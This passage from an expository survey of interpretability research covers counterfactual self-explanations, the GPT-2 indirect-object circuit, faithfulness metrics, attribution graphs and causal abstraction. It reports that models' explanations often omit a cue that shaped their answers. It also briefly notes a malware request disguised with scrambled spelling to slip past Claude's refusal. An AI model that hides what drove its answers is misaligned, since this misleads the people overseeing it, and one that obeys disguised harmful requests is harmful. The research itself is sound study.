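Activation patching starts with a corrupted prompt, which is similar to a counterfactual example, and then finds which activations carry the effect of the corruption to the output. Changing the input alone has two advantages over patching. First, the network computes every activation itself, so an ordinary prompt can't produce the artificial combinations of activations that make some patches misleading, though an adversarial input might. Second, a changed input affects a component and its backup together, so self-repair can't hide the prompt's effect on the output in the way it can hide a component's contribution.

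### Models that state counterfactuals about themselves

People can also ask a language model what would have changed its answer. They can test the reply by making the suggested change and giving the new input to the model in a fresh conversation.

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for counterfactuals to their own predictions. They used problems small enough to check every possible input, such as predicting whether someone earns over $50,000 from their age and education, so they could find exactly where each model's answer changed. When they asked for a counterfactual without further instruction, the suggested change altered the model's income prediction 97.14% of the time on average, but it was usually much larger than necessary. For example, when asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3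 often chose the largest house available. When they asked for the smallest change that would work, the success rate on the income task fell to 36.30%, because most of the changes were now too small. Even then, the models found an exact minimum only 14.9% of the time across the three tasks.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, reached a more favourable conclusion with ten LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 models of 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters. Each model classified film reviews and pairs of sentences, edited each text to reverse its own classification, and then classified the edited version. Larger models succeeded more often. The correlation between size and success rate was 0.87, and the success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Larger models also more often edited the words that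 human annotators had marked as important.

Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its performance, but they tested only models with at least 27 billion parameters and knew the smallest possible edit in each case. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text the edits kept, and do not claim that the edits were the smallest possible. A model may also need little self-knowledge to reverse a classification, since replacing "terrible" with "great" in a film review would probably change how any competent model classifies it. A stricter test of self-knowledge would compare each model's edits with edits written by another model.

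Kalyvas and colleagues also found that an explanation can look better while becoming less accurate. When they told models to identify the key evidence before editing the input, the edits became smaller and closer to the human annotations, but reversed the model's classification less often.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained models to answer what-if questions about themselves. They recorded how Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, then trained it to state how its answer would change if the hint were absent. A penalty during training kept the model's ordinary answers close to the original ones, but they still drifted, which left some of the training explanations out of date. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation fitted its new behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82%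 for judgements about moral dilemmas and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

The effect persisted when Guo and colleagues used explanations of a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, which agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of examples, but the trained model's accuracy about itself fell from 88% to 69%. When they patched activations at many layers and positions, patches that changed the answer tended to change the explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89. They take this as evidence that the model uses the same internal computation for both.

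The results are promising, but the questions specified which cue to consider, so the model had to predict the effect of removing the hint without having to discover that the hint mattered. Each model also learned only one such task. The correlation was already 0.527 in the model trained without the penalty, even though that model's explanations did not follow its new behaviour, so much of the correlation may be unrelated to the effect.

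*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes a standard of evidence for claims that a model's explanation draws on what caused its answer. The experiments add a sentence to each question saying that an expert chose a particular wrong option. In three models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. But when asked to explain their answers, three of the four models tested cited the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth in 6.4%. A model might still use the cue internally while writing an explanation that omits it. The paper pairs each kind of internal evidence of such use with a control that could show the evidence to be misleading.

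| Evidence that the explanation uses the cue | Another possible reason | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the cue's effect | They matter for writing any text | Similar components chosen at random |
| Copying activations from the answering run changes the explaining run | Any foreign activation would do so | Activations from a run with a different cue |
| Editing a direction that predicts the cue changes the explaining run | The fitting procedure finds influential directions anyway | A direction fitted after scrambling the cue labels |

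None of the evidence in the three main models passed. For instance, copied activations had an effect of 0.194 when they came from a run with the same cue and 0.189 when the cue was different. In the strongest case, editing the fitted direction had a clearly larger effect than editing a random direction of similar geometry, but a direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61–76% of that effect. A fourth model passed on one measure, although the compared edits differed in size. Changing the cue also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer, so this result doesn't show that the model used the expert's particular choice.

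Eftekharizadeh concludes only that these models' use of the cue is "not established", since they may use it in a way the tests missed. This doesn't contradict Guo and colleagues, who trained their models to explain themselves, but the same kind of control would strengthen their patching result. One could copy activations from a different question that calls for the same answer and explanation, and measure how much both outputs still change.

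### Counterfactual examples on the three accounts

For an interventionist, a counterfactual example supplies one intervention that changes the output, but not the generalisation that an explanation needs, which is why Buijsman objected to single counterfactuals. A true minimum does provide more general information, about invariance across a whole neighbourhood of the actual input, because no input closer than x′ gives the foil. For example, if a refused applicant's nearest counterfactual is an income of £45,000, no smaller rise in income would have been enough. This holds only if the search really found the minimum, which is rarely certain outside small problems like those of Mayne and colleagues.

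Counterfactual examples fit the contrastive account best. They require a foil, and they explain the output by the differences between the actual input and one that produces the foil. But a nearly minimal example can include differences that are not causes, which violates Lipton's difference condition.

On the mechanistic account, even a complete set of counterfactual examples gives only a phenomenal model, because it relates inputs to outputs and leaves out the parts between them. A language model's accurate statement that it would have answered B without the hint has the same limitation. It can help a mechanist decide which behaviour to investigate and which prompts to compare, but finding the parts responsible still requires intervening inside the network.

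## Circuit analysis and whether the parts found form a mechanism

Researchers who analyse circuits try to show not only that a component matters but also what it does and which other components it works with. The standard early example is the circuit that Wang, Variengien and colleagues found in GPT-2 small (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022). It performs the indirect object task, completing prompts such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small scored the correct name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

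Wang and colleagues propose that the model identifies the names in the text, removes any that occur twice and outputs the one that remains. They attribute this procedure to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and sort those 26 into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Position | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | the word after the first "John" | record that "John" came just before |
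| Duplicate token | 3 | the second "John" | attend to the first "John" and record where it is |
| Induction | 4 | the second "John" | do the same by way of the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | the last word | attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from the first |
| Name mover | 3 | the last word | attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | the last word | attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
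| Backup name mover | 8 | the last word | help to produce "Mary" if the name movers stop working |

### Tracing the circuit backwards

Wang and colleagues found most of these heads by path patching, which measures how much one head affects a chosen later component without the help of other heads. They compared each prompt with a version that had three unrelated names in place of the original ones, so that no name occurred twice. To test the path from a head h to a later component r, they took three steps:

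1. Run the model on both prompts and save the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with h set to its value from the other prompt and every other head held at its original value. Save the value that r would now have.
3. Run the original prompt once more, change only r to the saved value, and measure the logit difference.

Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. Patching the direct path from three heads to the output lowered the logit difference, and they called these heads name movers. To check that the heads copy what they attend to, the researchers used the heads' weights to calculate what each would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

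Something must direct the name movers to "Mary" rather than "John". Patching into the vectors that determine where the name movers attend identified the four S-inhibition heads. Tracing back another step led to heads that act at the second "John", and tracing back once more led to the previous token heads.

The S-inhibition heads pass on two signals, one indicating which name to avoid and the other indicating where that name first occurred. To separate them, the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from altered prompts. The table shows the resulting logit differences.

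| Signal about the name | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The rule 2.31p + 0.99t fits all six numbers with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference. Here p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and t is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows. This is the kind of generalisation Woodward asks for, because its variables have names that people understand and it relates several interventions to their outcomes, including three that make the model prefer "John". But Wang and colleagues chose the two coefficients to fit these same six numbers, so the rule still needs a test on new ones.

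### The heads and Craver's test

On Craver's test, changing a part should change what the system does, and vice versa. The S-inhibition heads meet both conditions. Running the circuit without them lowered the logit difference from about 3.1 to 0.24. Replacing their outputs with those from a prompt that reversed the two names' roles changed it from 3.55 to −3.16, almost an exact reversal. The second experiment also shows that the heads respond to the task, since the replacement would have changed nothing if their outputs had been the same for both prompts. Because the outputs came from real prompts, this experiment also meets Craver's later requirement that a part's activity match its normal activity.

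The name movers' attention follows the right name, so they also respond to the task. But when Wang and colleagues removed all three, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. Of the heads not already in another class, the researchers called the eight with the largest direct effects backup name movers. Four of these behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, one mostly copies "John", and one seems to track the subjects of clauses. The negative name movers changed too, and one of them started to favour the right name.

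A naive use of Craver's test would therefore leave out the three heads that do most of the copying. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) correct for this by holding some later components at their original values, a method taken from Halpern's definition of an actual cause. Without this correction, patching the backups has a larger effect than patching the name movers, 0.74 against 0.14. When they average over many choices of which components to patch and which to hold fixed, the name movers have the larger effect, 1.16 against 0.60. The backups also contribute a little in the intact model, as Gong and colleagues found, so they belong to the mechanism, although their name describes only what they do after damage.

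The circuit omits some parts that Craver's test would include. Wang and colleagues did not study the MLPs because only attention heads move information between words. But removing the first MLP layer makes the model give the wrong name a higher probability than the right one, and so does removing all the later MLP layers together. The first MLP layer's output at each name also depends on what the name is, so the layer is not just a background condition like the heartbeat in Craver's example. Since its output changes with the task and the model's performance depends on it, there is as much reason to include it in the mechanism as most of the heads.

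### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues evaluated the circuit as a whole with three criteria that later researchers widely adopted. Let M be the full model and C the circuit. For any set of heads S, let F(S) be the average logit difference when the activation of every head outside S is replaced with that head's average over prompts with three unrelated names.

*Faithfulness* requires F(C) to be close to F(M). The circuit reached about 3.10 against the model's 3.56, or 87%.

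*Completeness* requires the circuit and the model to perform similarly when the same heads are removed from both. A circuit that contains only one of two redundant routes can be perfectly faithful, but removing that route would ruin the circuit's performance and not the model's. The difference |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should therefore be small for every set K of heads in the circuit. There are about 67 million such sets, so the researchers tested a sample. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small differences. A search for sets with large differences found one with a difference of 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference.

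*Minimality* requires that, for each head in the circuit, removing that head makes a clear difference once some set of other heads has been removed. All 26 heads passed, with effects of at least 1% of the original logit difference. The test is lenient because a head needs only one such set to pass. Two of the backups passed because their removal lowered the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41 after the name movers and negative name movers had been removed.

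Faithfulness by itself establishes little. Wang and colleagues also built a simpler circuit with half as many heads, leaving out all the backup and negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than that of the 26-head circuit, presumably because it lacks the heads that lower the right answer's logit. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads showed that the simpler circuit was less complete. But when they searched for the removals that gave the worst results, both circuits did about equally badly, so GPT-2 small has some way of doing this task that neither circuit includes.

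The account did help the researchers find a weakness in the model. If the model avoids whichever name occurs twice, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. When they added sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final sentence, the model wrongly preferred "John" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding an extra "John" there instead lowered the error rate to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this without the circuit. They also found that the S-inhibition heads attend to the extra "Mary", which their account does not cover.

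### What the comparison prompts hid

The fact in this study is "Mary" and the foil is "John". The study also compares prompts in which one name occurs twice with prompts in which no name does. Both kinds use the same sentence templates, so the average activations preserve what the templates have in common, including the grammar and the need for the next word to be a name.

The circuit can therefore explain why the model chose "Mary" rather than "John", but not why it chose a name at all. This matters because the model gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small gets 79.7% of such prompts right, far below the 99.3% when only the two names are compared. Most of the errors presumably come from prompts on which the model ranks some other word above both names, which the circuit does not explain.

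The comparison also does not show how the model recognises names, the first step of the proposed algorithm. No class of heads in the circuit performs this step. Two of the three duplicate token heads respond to repeated tokens even in random strings, so they are not detecting names. Whatever distinguishes "Mary" from "store" has the same function in both kinds of prompt, so averaging leaves it in place.

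Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, argue that an ablation partly defines the task a circuit has to perform. Their example is a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its workings are known exactly. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Setting the connection to zero destroys this information, but replacing its value with the one from another input changes nothing. Earlier researchers had tested three automatic search methods against the circuit needed under zero ablation, and all three made mistakes. But the methods were designed for ablation with activations from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues tested them against the circuit needed under that kind of ablation, all three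 recovered it perfectly.

### How far 87% depends on the method

Miller and colleagues also recalculated the faithfulness of the indirect object circuit with other reasonable methods. Some results were above 100%, meaning that the circuit favored "Mary" over "John" more strongly than the full model did. Others were below 0%, meaning that the circuit favored "John".

| Change to the original method | Effect on the score |
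|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | much higher |
| Use activations from single prompts instead of averages | lower |
| Ablate at every word, ignoring the positions the circuit specifies | lower |
| Average over more prompts | higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | higher |

Ablating connections at the specified positions comes closest to testing what Wang and colleagues claimed, and it gave a median score well over 100%. Even with the method fixed, scores varied greatly between prompts. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. An average of 87% therefore includes many prompts on which the circuit overshoots and many on which it falls short.

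Researchers found similar problems with a circuit for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. When they replaced all of the model's activations with averages, the model was right about a third of the time, as it would be by guessing. When they instead used activations from an athlete in a different sport, it was right 0% of the time, because the new activations carried a wrong answer. For an interventionist, these scores don't contradict each other, since each measures the effect of a different intervention. But it makes no sense to call a circuit "87% faithful" without saying which intervention the researchers used.

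### Automated searches

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand, but researchers now mostly use programs. ACDC tests connections by patching and discards those that make little difference. EAP estimates the effects of patching from gradients, which is much faster, and EAP-IG improves the estimates by combining gradients from several points between two inputs. Edge-SP uses training to learn which connections to keep.

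Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared these methods on four tasks for which people had already found circuits. They made each method return circuits of the same size as the published one, then measured how often a circuit gave the same answer as the model. They also checked, for pairs of circuits from the same method, whether the more "faithful" one, whose output probabilities were closer to the model's, gave the right answer more often.

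| Source of the circuit | Agreement with the model on indirect objects | Pairs ranked the wrong way round, all four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| People | 99.00% | |
| EAP | 90.47% | 15.9% |
| EAP-IG | 98.07% | 24.4% |
| ACDC | 94.72% | 20.6% |
| Edge-SP | 85.58% | 13.2% |

The wrong choices here lowered agreement by only 0.9 to 2 percentage points on average. Some disagreement is also unavoidable, because a circuit can match the model's probabilities closely and still get more borderline answers wrong. Ablating with zeros was worse. For Edge-SP, it ranked 42.9% of pairs the wrong way round, and those errors lowered agreement by nearly 12 points on average. Circuits found by people can also do poorly. The published circuit for completing the documentation of Python functions agreed with its model on only 34% of answers.

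Geng and colleagues attribute wrong rankings to the altered inputs that a circuit receives when an experimenter replaces everything around it. They chose 100 wrongly ranked pairs of circuits and restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits. In 96 pairs, they found a restoration that corrected the ranking and also worked on new prompts. Since they tried up to 50 restorations per pair, this shows that the missing signals can change the ranking, but not that they usually cause the error. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough, so these circuits depended heavily on a few inputs from outside them.

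Vaidyanathan and colleagues try to improve both the search and the scoring. Their program, JuntaLearner, patches sets of heads together while holding some later heads fixed, and gradually learns which sets do the most damage. They add two measures to faithfulness. *Kill* is the share of the model's performance that disappears when they patch the circuit itself:

kill = (intact performance − performance with the circuit patched) / (intact performance − performance with all heads patched).

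*Net* subtracts the average damage that the same patch does to other tasks. On five tasks in three models of up to 8 billion parameters, JuntaLearner did better on both measures than EAP and EAP-IG, and at least as well as patching every head individually. Net helps to detect heads that every task needs. However, a low Net score does not show that a head is only a background condition, because mechanisms can share parts. Induction heads, for instance, help both to continue repeated text and to identify indirect objects.

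### Attribution graphs

Attention heads, like single neurons, can do many unrelated jobs. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use features as the parts of a circuit instead. They train a *cross-layer transcoder*, a network that reads the residual stream and predicts the MLPs' outputs from a small number of active features. Replacing the MLPs with it gives a *replacement model*. With 10 million features, the replacement for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts.

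That is too inaccurate for explaining a particular output, so the researchers adjust the replacement model for each prompt. They add an *error node* wherever the features fail to reproduce an MLP's output, and they fix the attention weights at their original values. The adjusted model matches every activation of the original on that prompt. An *attribution graph* uses arrows to show how the adjusted model's features influence one another and the output. An arrow's strength is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a weight that connects it to the later feature. Since a full graph can have millions of arrows, a program keeps only the parts that most influence the output.

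The error nodes guarantee that the activations match, so the match is no evidence that the graph is right. The evidence has to come from interventions on the original model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes many such tests on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in 2024. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features then promote "Austin". The Dallas features also promote "Austin" directly, without going through Texas.

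When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named another state's capital. Suppressing the features for "capital" weakened the features for naming a capital but hardly changed the Texas features. The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This swap is the strongest evidence for the graph, because few other accounts would predict that answer. It also supports a full contrastive explanation, that the model said "Austin" rather than "Sacramento" because its Texas features were active rather than its California ones.

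The suppression tests are weaker. The researchers set features to negative values, which these features never have in normal operation. They also hold some activations fixed, which guarantees certain predicted effects. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. In a broader test on the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of removing the earlier feature from the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. Predictions were reasonably accurate one layer after an intervention, but the errors grew quickly over later layers.

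Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. One reason for failure is the error nodes, which have arrows going out but none coming in. For the 10-million-feature transcoder, the researchers could trace only 61% of the influence on the output back to the prompt through features. In one case, Claude refused a request for malware that the user had disguised with scrambled capitals and spelling. Almost everything in the graph above the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

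Fixing the attention weights also limits what the graph can explain. Asked when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, the model answers "B". The graph traces this to features that respond to the text after "(B)", but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, so it can't explain why the model chose B rather than A. The graphs also show only active features, although an answer may depend on a feature being suppressed. To find suppressed features, Ameisen and colleagues had to choose a foil, for example by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented Michael Batkin.

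People still do much of the work of grouping features and naming the groups. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* describes a program that groups features by how they respond to test prompts. On two graphs about capital cities, an average of 53% of the influence could be traced back through the features the program kept.

### Mechanisms, sketches and lists of causes

Few circuits in trained networks qualify as fully described mechanisms. The curve detectors that Cammarata and colleagues rebuilt by hand come close, because the rebuilt versions also detected curves.

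The indirect object circuit is a sketch with one well-tested section. Wang and colleagues can say what the parts do from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers, what passes between them and what happens when it changes. They can say much less about the earlier parts of the network. They do not know why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", and they did not check from the weights that the duplicate token heads copy information about position. They also did not work out how the induction heads here differ from those described in earlier research. The MLPs and the recognition of names are unexplained too.

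The Dallas graph is also a sketch and covers a single output. Before the interventions, it was only a how-possibly model, since it described the replacement model and not Claude. The swap to California tested one of its steps in Claude. The graph for the multiple-choice question does not reach that stage. It lists some causes of "B" but leaves out the process that selected that answer.

By default, automated searches produce lists of causes. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) follows a common procedure, which is to rank connections with EAP-IG and keep the smallest circuit that reaches 85% faithfulness. This identifies connections that matter together, but someone still has to find out what they do. An experiment in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) suggests that raising the threshold would not help. In an 8-billion-parameter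 Llama model, a circuit found with arithmetic prompts scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.04 on identifying indirect objects, which involves choosing between two names. A circuit of the same size, found with an even mixture of both kinds of prompt, scored 0.92 and 0.84. One mechanism is very unlikely to perform both tasks, yet the mixed circuit's scores could be mistaken for those of a single mechanism.

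## Matching a network to an algorithm, and why many algorithms fit

After a circuit search finds parts of a network, researchers still have to work out what those parts do together. They can also start by writing down an algorithm for the task, then test whether the network produces its answers in the same way. It does so if the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network, meaning that interventions on the algorithm and matching interventions on the network have matching effects. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, compare a neural network to the weather or an economy, which also consist of huge numbers of small interacting variables that a few larger ones may summarise.

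### A network that compares two pairs

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of objects and must say whether both pairs show the same relation. The correct answer is "yes" for two identical shapes and two identical faces, or for two different shapes and two different faces, and "no" when one pair is identical and the other is mismatched.

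An obvious algorithm first sets B₁ to 1 if the first two objects match and to 0 if they don't. It then sets B₂ in the same way for the last two. Finally, it answers "same relation" if B₁ = B₂ and "different relation" otherwise.

The network takes four inputs, each 0 or 1. Its first hidden layer computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

Let p = h₁ + h₂ and q = h₃ + h₄, so that p is 0 if the first pair match and 1 if they don't, and q does the same for the second pair. The next layer computes ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q, and the output is

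y = ReLU(ReLU(p − q) + ReLU(q − p) − 0.99p − 0.99q).

An output of 0 means "same relation" and anything above 0 means "different relation".

| Run | p | q | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | same |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | different |
| (1, 0, 1, 0), with h₁ and h₂ copied from a run that starts (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | different |

The last run is an *interchange intervention*, which is activation patching combined with a prediction of the network's output. The researcher runs the network on a *base* input, here (1, 0, 1, 0), and copies in some activations from a run on a *source* input. The researcher makes the corresponding swap in the algorithm to get the prediction. B₁ corresponds to the pair h₁ and h₂. It is 1 if the two are equal and 0 if they differ. Copying their values from a run that starts (0, 0) therefore changes B₁ from 0 to 1. B₂ stays at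 0, so the algorithm now answers "different", as the network does.

In general, let τ translate states of the network N into states of the algorithm A, and let ω translate interventions on N into interventions on A. Then A is an abstraction of N if

τ(N after i) = A after ω(i)

for every intervention i that ω covers. Intervening on the network and then translating the result has to give the same answer as translating the intervention and making it in the algorithm. If each of the algorithm's variables also has its own separate group of network variables, as in this example, the abstraction is *constructive*.

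The algorithm matches the network only for some hidden values and inputs. If we set h₁ and h₂ both to 1 and the second pair is (0, 0), the translation maps the equal values to "first pair match", so the algorithm predicts "same", but y is 0.02, which means "different". The definition allows for this by leaving the translation undefined for values that no input produces. The match also depends on the inputs being 0 or 1. Both pairs in (1, 0, 0.001, 0) are mismatched, so the algorithm predicts "same", but y is about 0.008. In Woodward's terms, the algorithm is a generalisation that is invariant under some interventions but not others.

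### Searching for a match in a trained network

Someone designed that network by hand. In a trained network, a variable of the algorithm seldom has neurons to itself. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that tests whether two inputs are both 1:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂, h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂, y = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8.

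The network answers "true" when y is positive, which happens only for the input (1, 1), where y = 0.08. If h₁ stored the first input, copying h₁ from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) should make the network answer "true". The copy raises h₁ from −0.34 to 0.60, but y is only 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network still answers "false".

The network matches the algorithm, but its individual neurons don't match individual variables, because (h₁, h₂) is (x₁, x₂) rotated by 20 degrees. If we rotate the activations back, swap the first coordinate and rotate them forward again, y becomes 0.08 and the network outputs "true".

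Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method at the centre of the dispute over the subspace illusion, learns such a rotation:

1. Choose a layer, and decide how many rotated coordinates will stand for the algorithm's variable.
2. Run the network on a base and a source input, rotate both sets of activations, copy the chosen coordinates from source to base, and rotate back.
3. Let the network finish, and compare its output with what the algorithm gives after the corresponding swap.
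4. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to bring the two outputs closer, leaving the network's own weights alone, and repeat.

The score is *interchange intervention accuracy*, the percentage of swaps on new inputs after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. On a network trained to compare two pairs, DAS reached 100% for the three-step algorithm, although searches that assigned whole neurons to B₁ and B₂ had found no exact match.

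A perfect score can still mislead. Geiger, Wu and colleagues also trained a language model to judge whether one sentence entails another when the two differ by a single word. They proposed that the model computes a variable for whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal", and DAS matched this variable with 100% accuracy. But the coordinates DAS found split into one part for each word. At that layer, the model had stored the identities of the two words and had not yet computed the relation between them. The network that compared pairs passed the same check, since its coordinates for "the first pair match" did not split into one part for each object.

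### Counting the explanations of one small network

In very small networks, researchers can list and test every candidate explanation. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for a network trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had on average 535.8 valid interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of about 45,500 combinations of circuit and interpretation. When they started from candidate algorithms instead, they found 159 mappings onto the network's activations with a perfect interchange score. The numbers grew with the size of the network.

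Some of this variety may be harmless. Consider a network that computes XOR with two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), y = h₁ − 2h₂.

Since h₁ is positive if either input is 1, it looks like an OR gate, and h₂ looks like an AND gate. If we take a positive value to mean "false" instead of "true", OR becomes NOR and AND becomes NAND. Choosing separately for each unit gives four interpretations that differ only in their labels. Having 85 circuits is more troubling, because they place the computation in different parts of the network.

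### Every algorithm for the task

Using a different translation can also change which algorithm a network appears to run. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit that solves the pairs task in one step. A unit d₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies it. Another unit, d₁, records whether the first pair match, but no other unit uses its value. If we define b₁ as d₁, and b₂ as 1 when d₁ and d₂ are equal and 0 otherwise, then b₁, b₂ and the output are related exactly as in the three-step algorithm.

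Changing b₁ by itself, however, takes an unusual intervention. Overwriting d₁ also changes b₂ and leaves the output unchanged. To set b₁ to 0 without changing b₂, an experimenter has to fix d₁ at 0 and also give d₂ a new rule, under which it encodes only whether the second pair differ. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that exact agreement under interventions doesn't show where in a network each of the algorithm's variables is represented.

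Without some restriction on translations, there is no end to this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if a translation can be any invertible function of a layer's activations, then any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for that task. They assume that:

1. the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are;
2. at every layer, different inputs produce different activations;
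3. at every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activations that would produce it;
4. the network has enough layers and neurons, in a suitable order, to give each of the algorithm's variables a place;
5. the network solves the task.

The theorem concerns swaps of values from actual runs, which are the swaps researchers normally make. Roughly, it holds because each input leaves a unique pattern of activations. A complicated enough translation can identify the input from its pattern and assign the algorithm's variables the values they should have for that input. After a swap, it can choose a pattern that makes the rest of the network produce the required answer. The translation then carries out the algorithm's computation, and the network provides little more than a label for each input and a way to produce each output.

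Sutter, Minder and colleagues also showed that such translations can be learned in practice. They replaced the rotation in DAS with a neural network that can be run in reverse, and looked for a variable recording the order of the names in indirect object prompts. They found perfect matches in Pythia language models whose weights were still random. They also matched the algorithm to trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task. A model with 410 million parameters began to solve the task only around training step 3,000, but a translation with eight layers scored nearly 100% at every stage of the model's training.

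The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the translation. For the pairs task, the experimenters also tried an algorithm that copies the first object and then does everything else in one step. Its score stayed near chance level, 50%, with every kind of translation they tried. They attribute this to the limited capacity of their translating network.

### Rocks, walls and neural networks

Philosophers had a similar argument about physical computation decades earlier. On a simple view, a physical system runs a program if we can pair its states with the program's states so that one sequence follows the other. Hilary Putnam objected in 1988 that any ordinary object, even a rock, would then run every program of a certain simple kind, because its physical state keeps changing and we can pair each new state with the program's next step. John Searle made a similar objection in 1992 about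 the wall behind his back. David Chalmers replied that pairing one actual sequence isn't enough, because the system must also have separate parts that correspond to the parts of the computation, and those parts would have to behave correctly even in circumstances that never arise.

Causal abstraction imposes both of these requirements, but the new theorem still holds, as Geiger, Harding and Icard point out. The theorem is weaker than Putnam's claim in one respect, because it covers only networks that already give the right answers and so doesn't apply to a rock. But an explanation of how a network solves a task is supposed to identify which of the algorithms that would solve it the network uses, and under the theorem they all fit equally well.

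This is awkward for interventionists. Franklin-Hall objected that they let almost anything count as a variable. Because they do, even the strangest match between a network and an algorithm fully meets a minimal interventionist standard, as Geiger, Harding and Icard accept. An experimenter can use the match to correctly answer every what-if question that can be posed in the algorithm's terms, and to work out how to control the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard are willing to say that the network implements the algorithm, but they deny that every such match is a good explanation. Something besides intervention therefore has to separate the good explanations from the rest.

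### Allowing only linear mappings

Most researchers already restrict the translation to rotations or other linear maps, because a layer usually begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs. It can therefore easily use information that lies along a direction, but may be unable to use information that takes a complicated function to extract. The Pythia experiments offer some support for this restriction, because linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. Sutter, Minder and colleagues find this suggestive but admit that they can't turn the intuition into an argument. A linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task itself.

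Allowing only linear maps can also exclude the correct match. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store them in a way that no linear map captures. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model, but that is weak evidence that none exists, because nearly everyone searches with linear maps.

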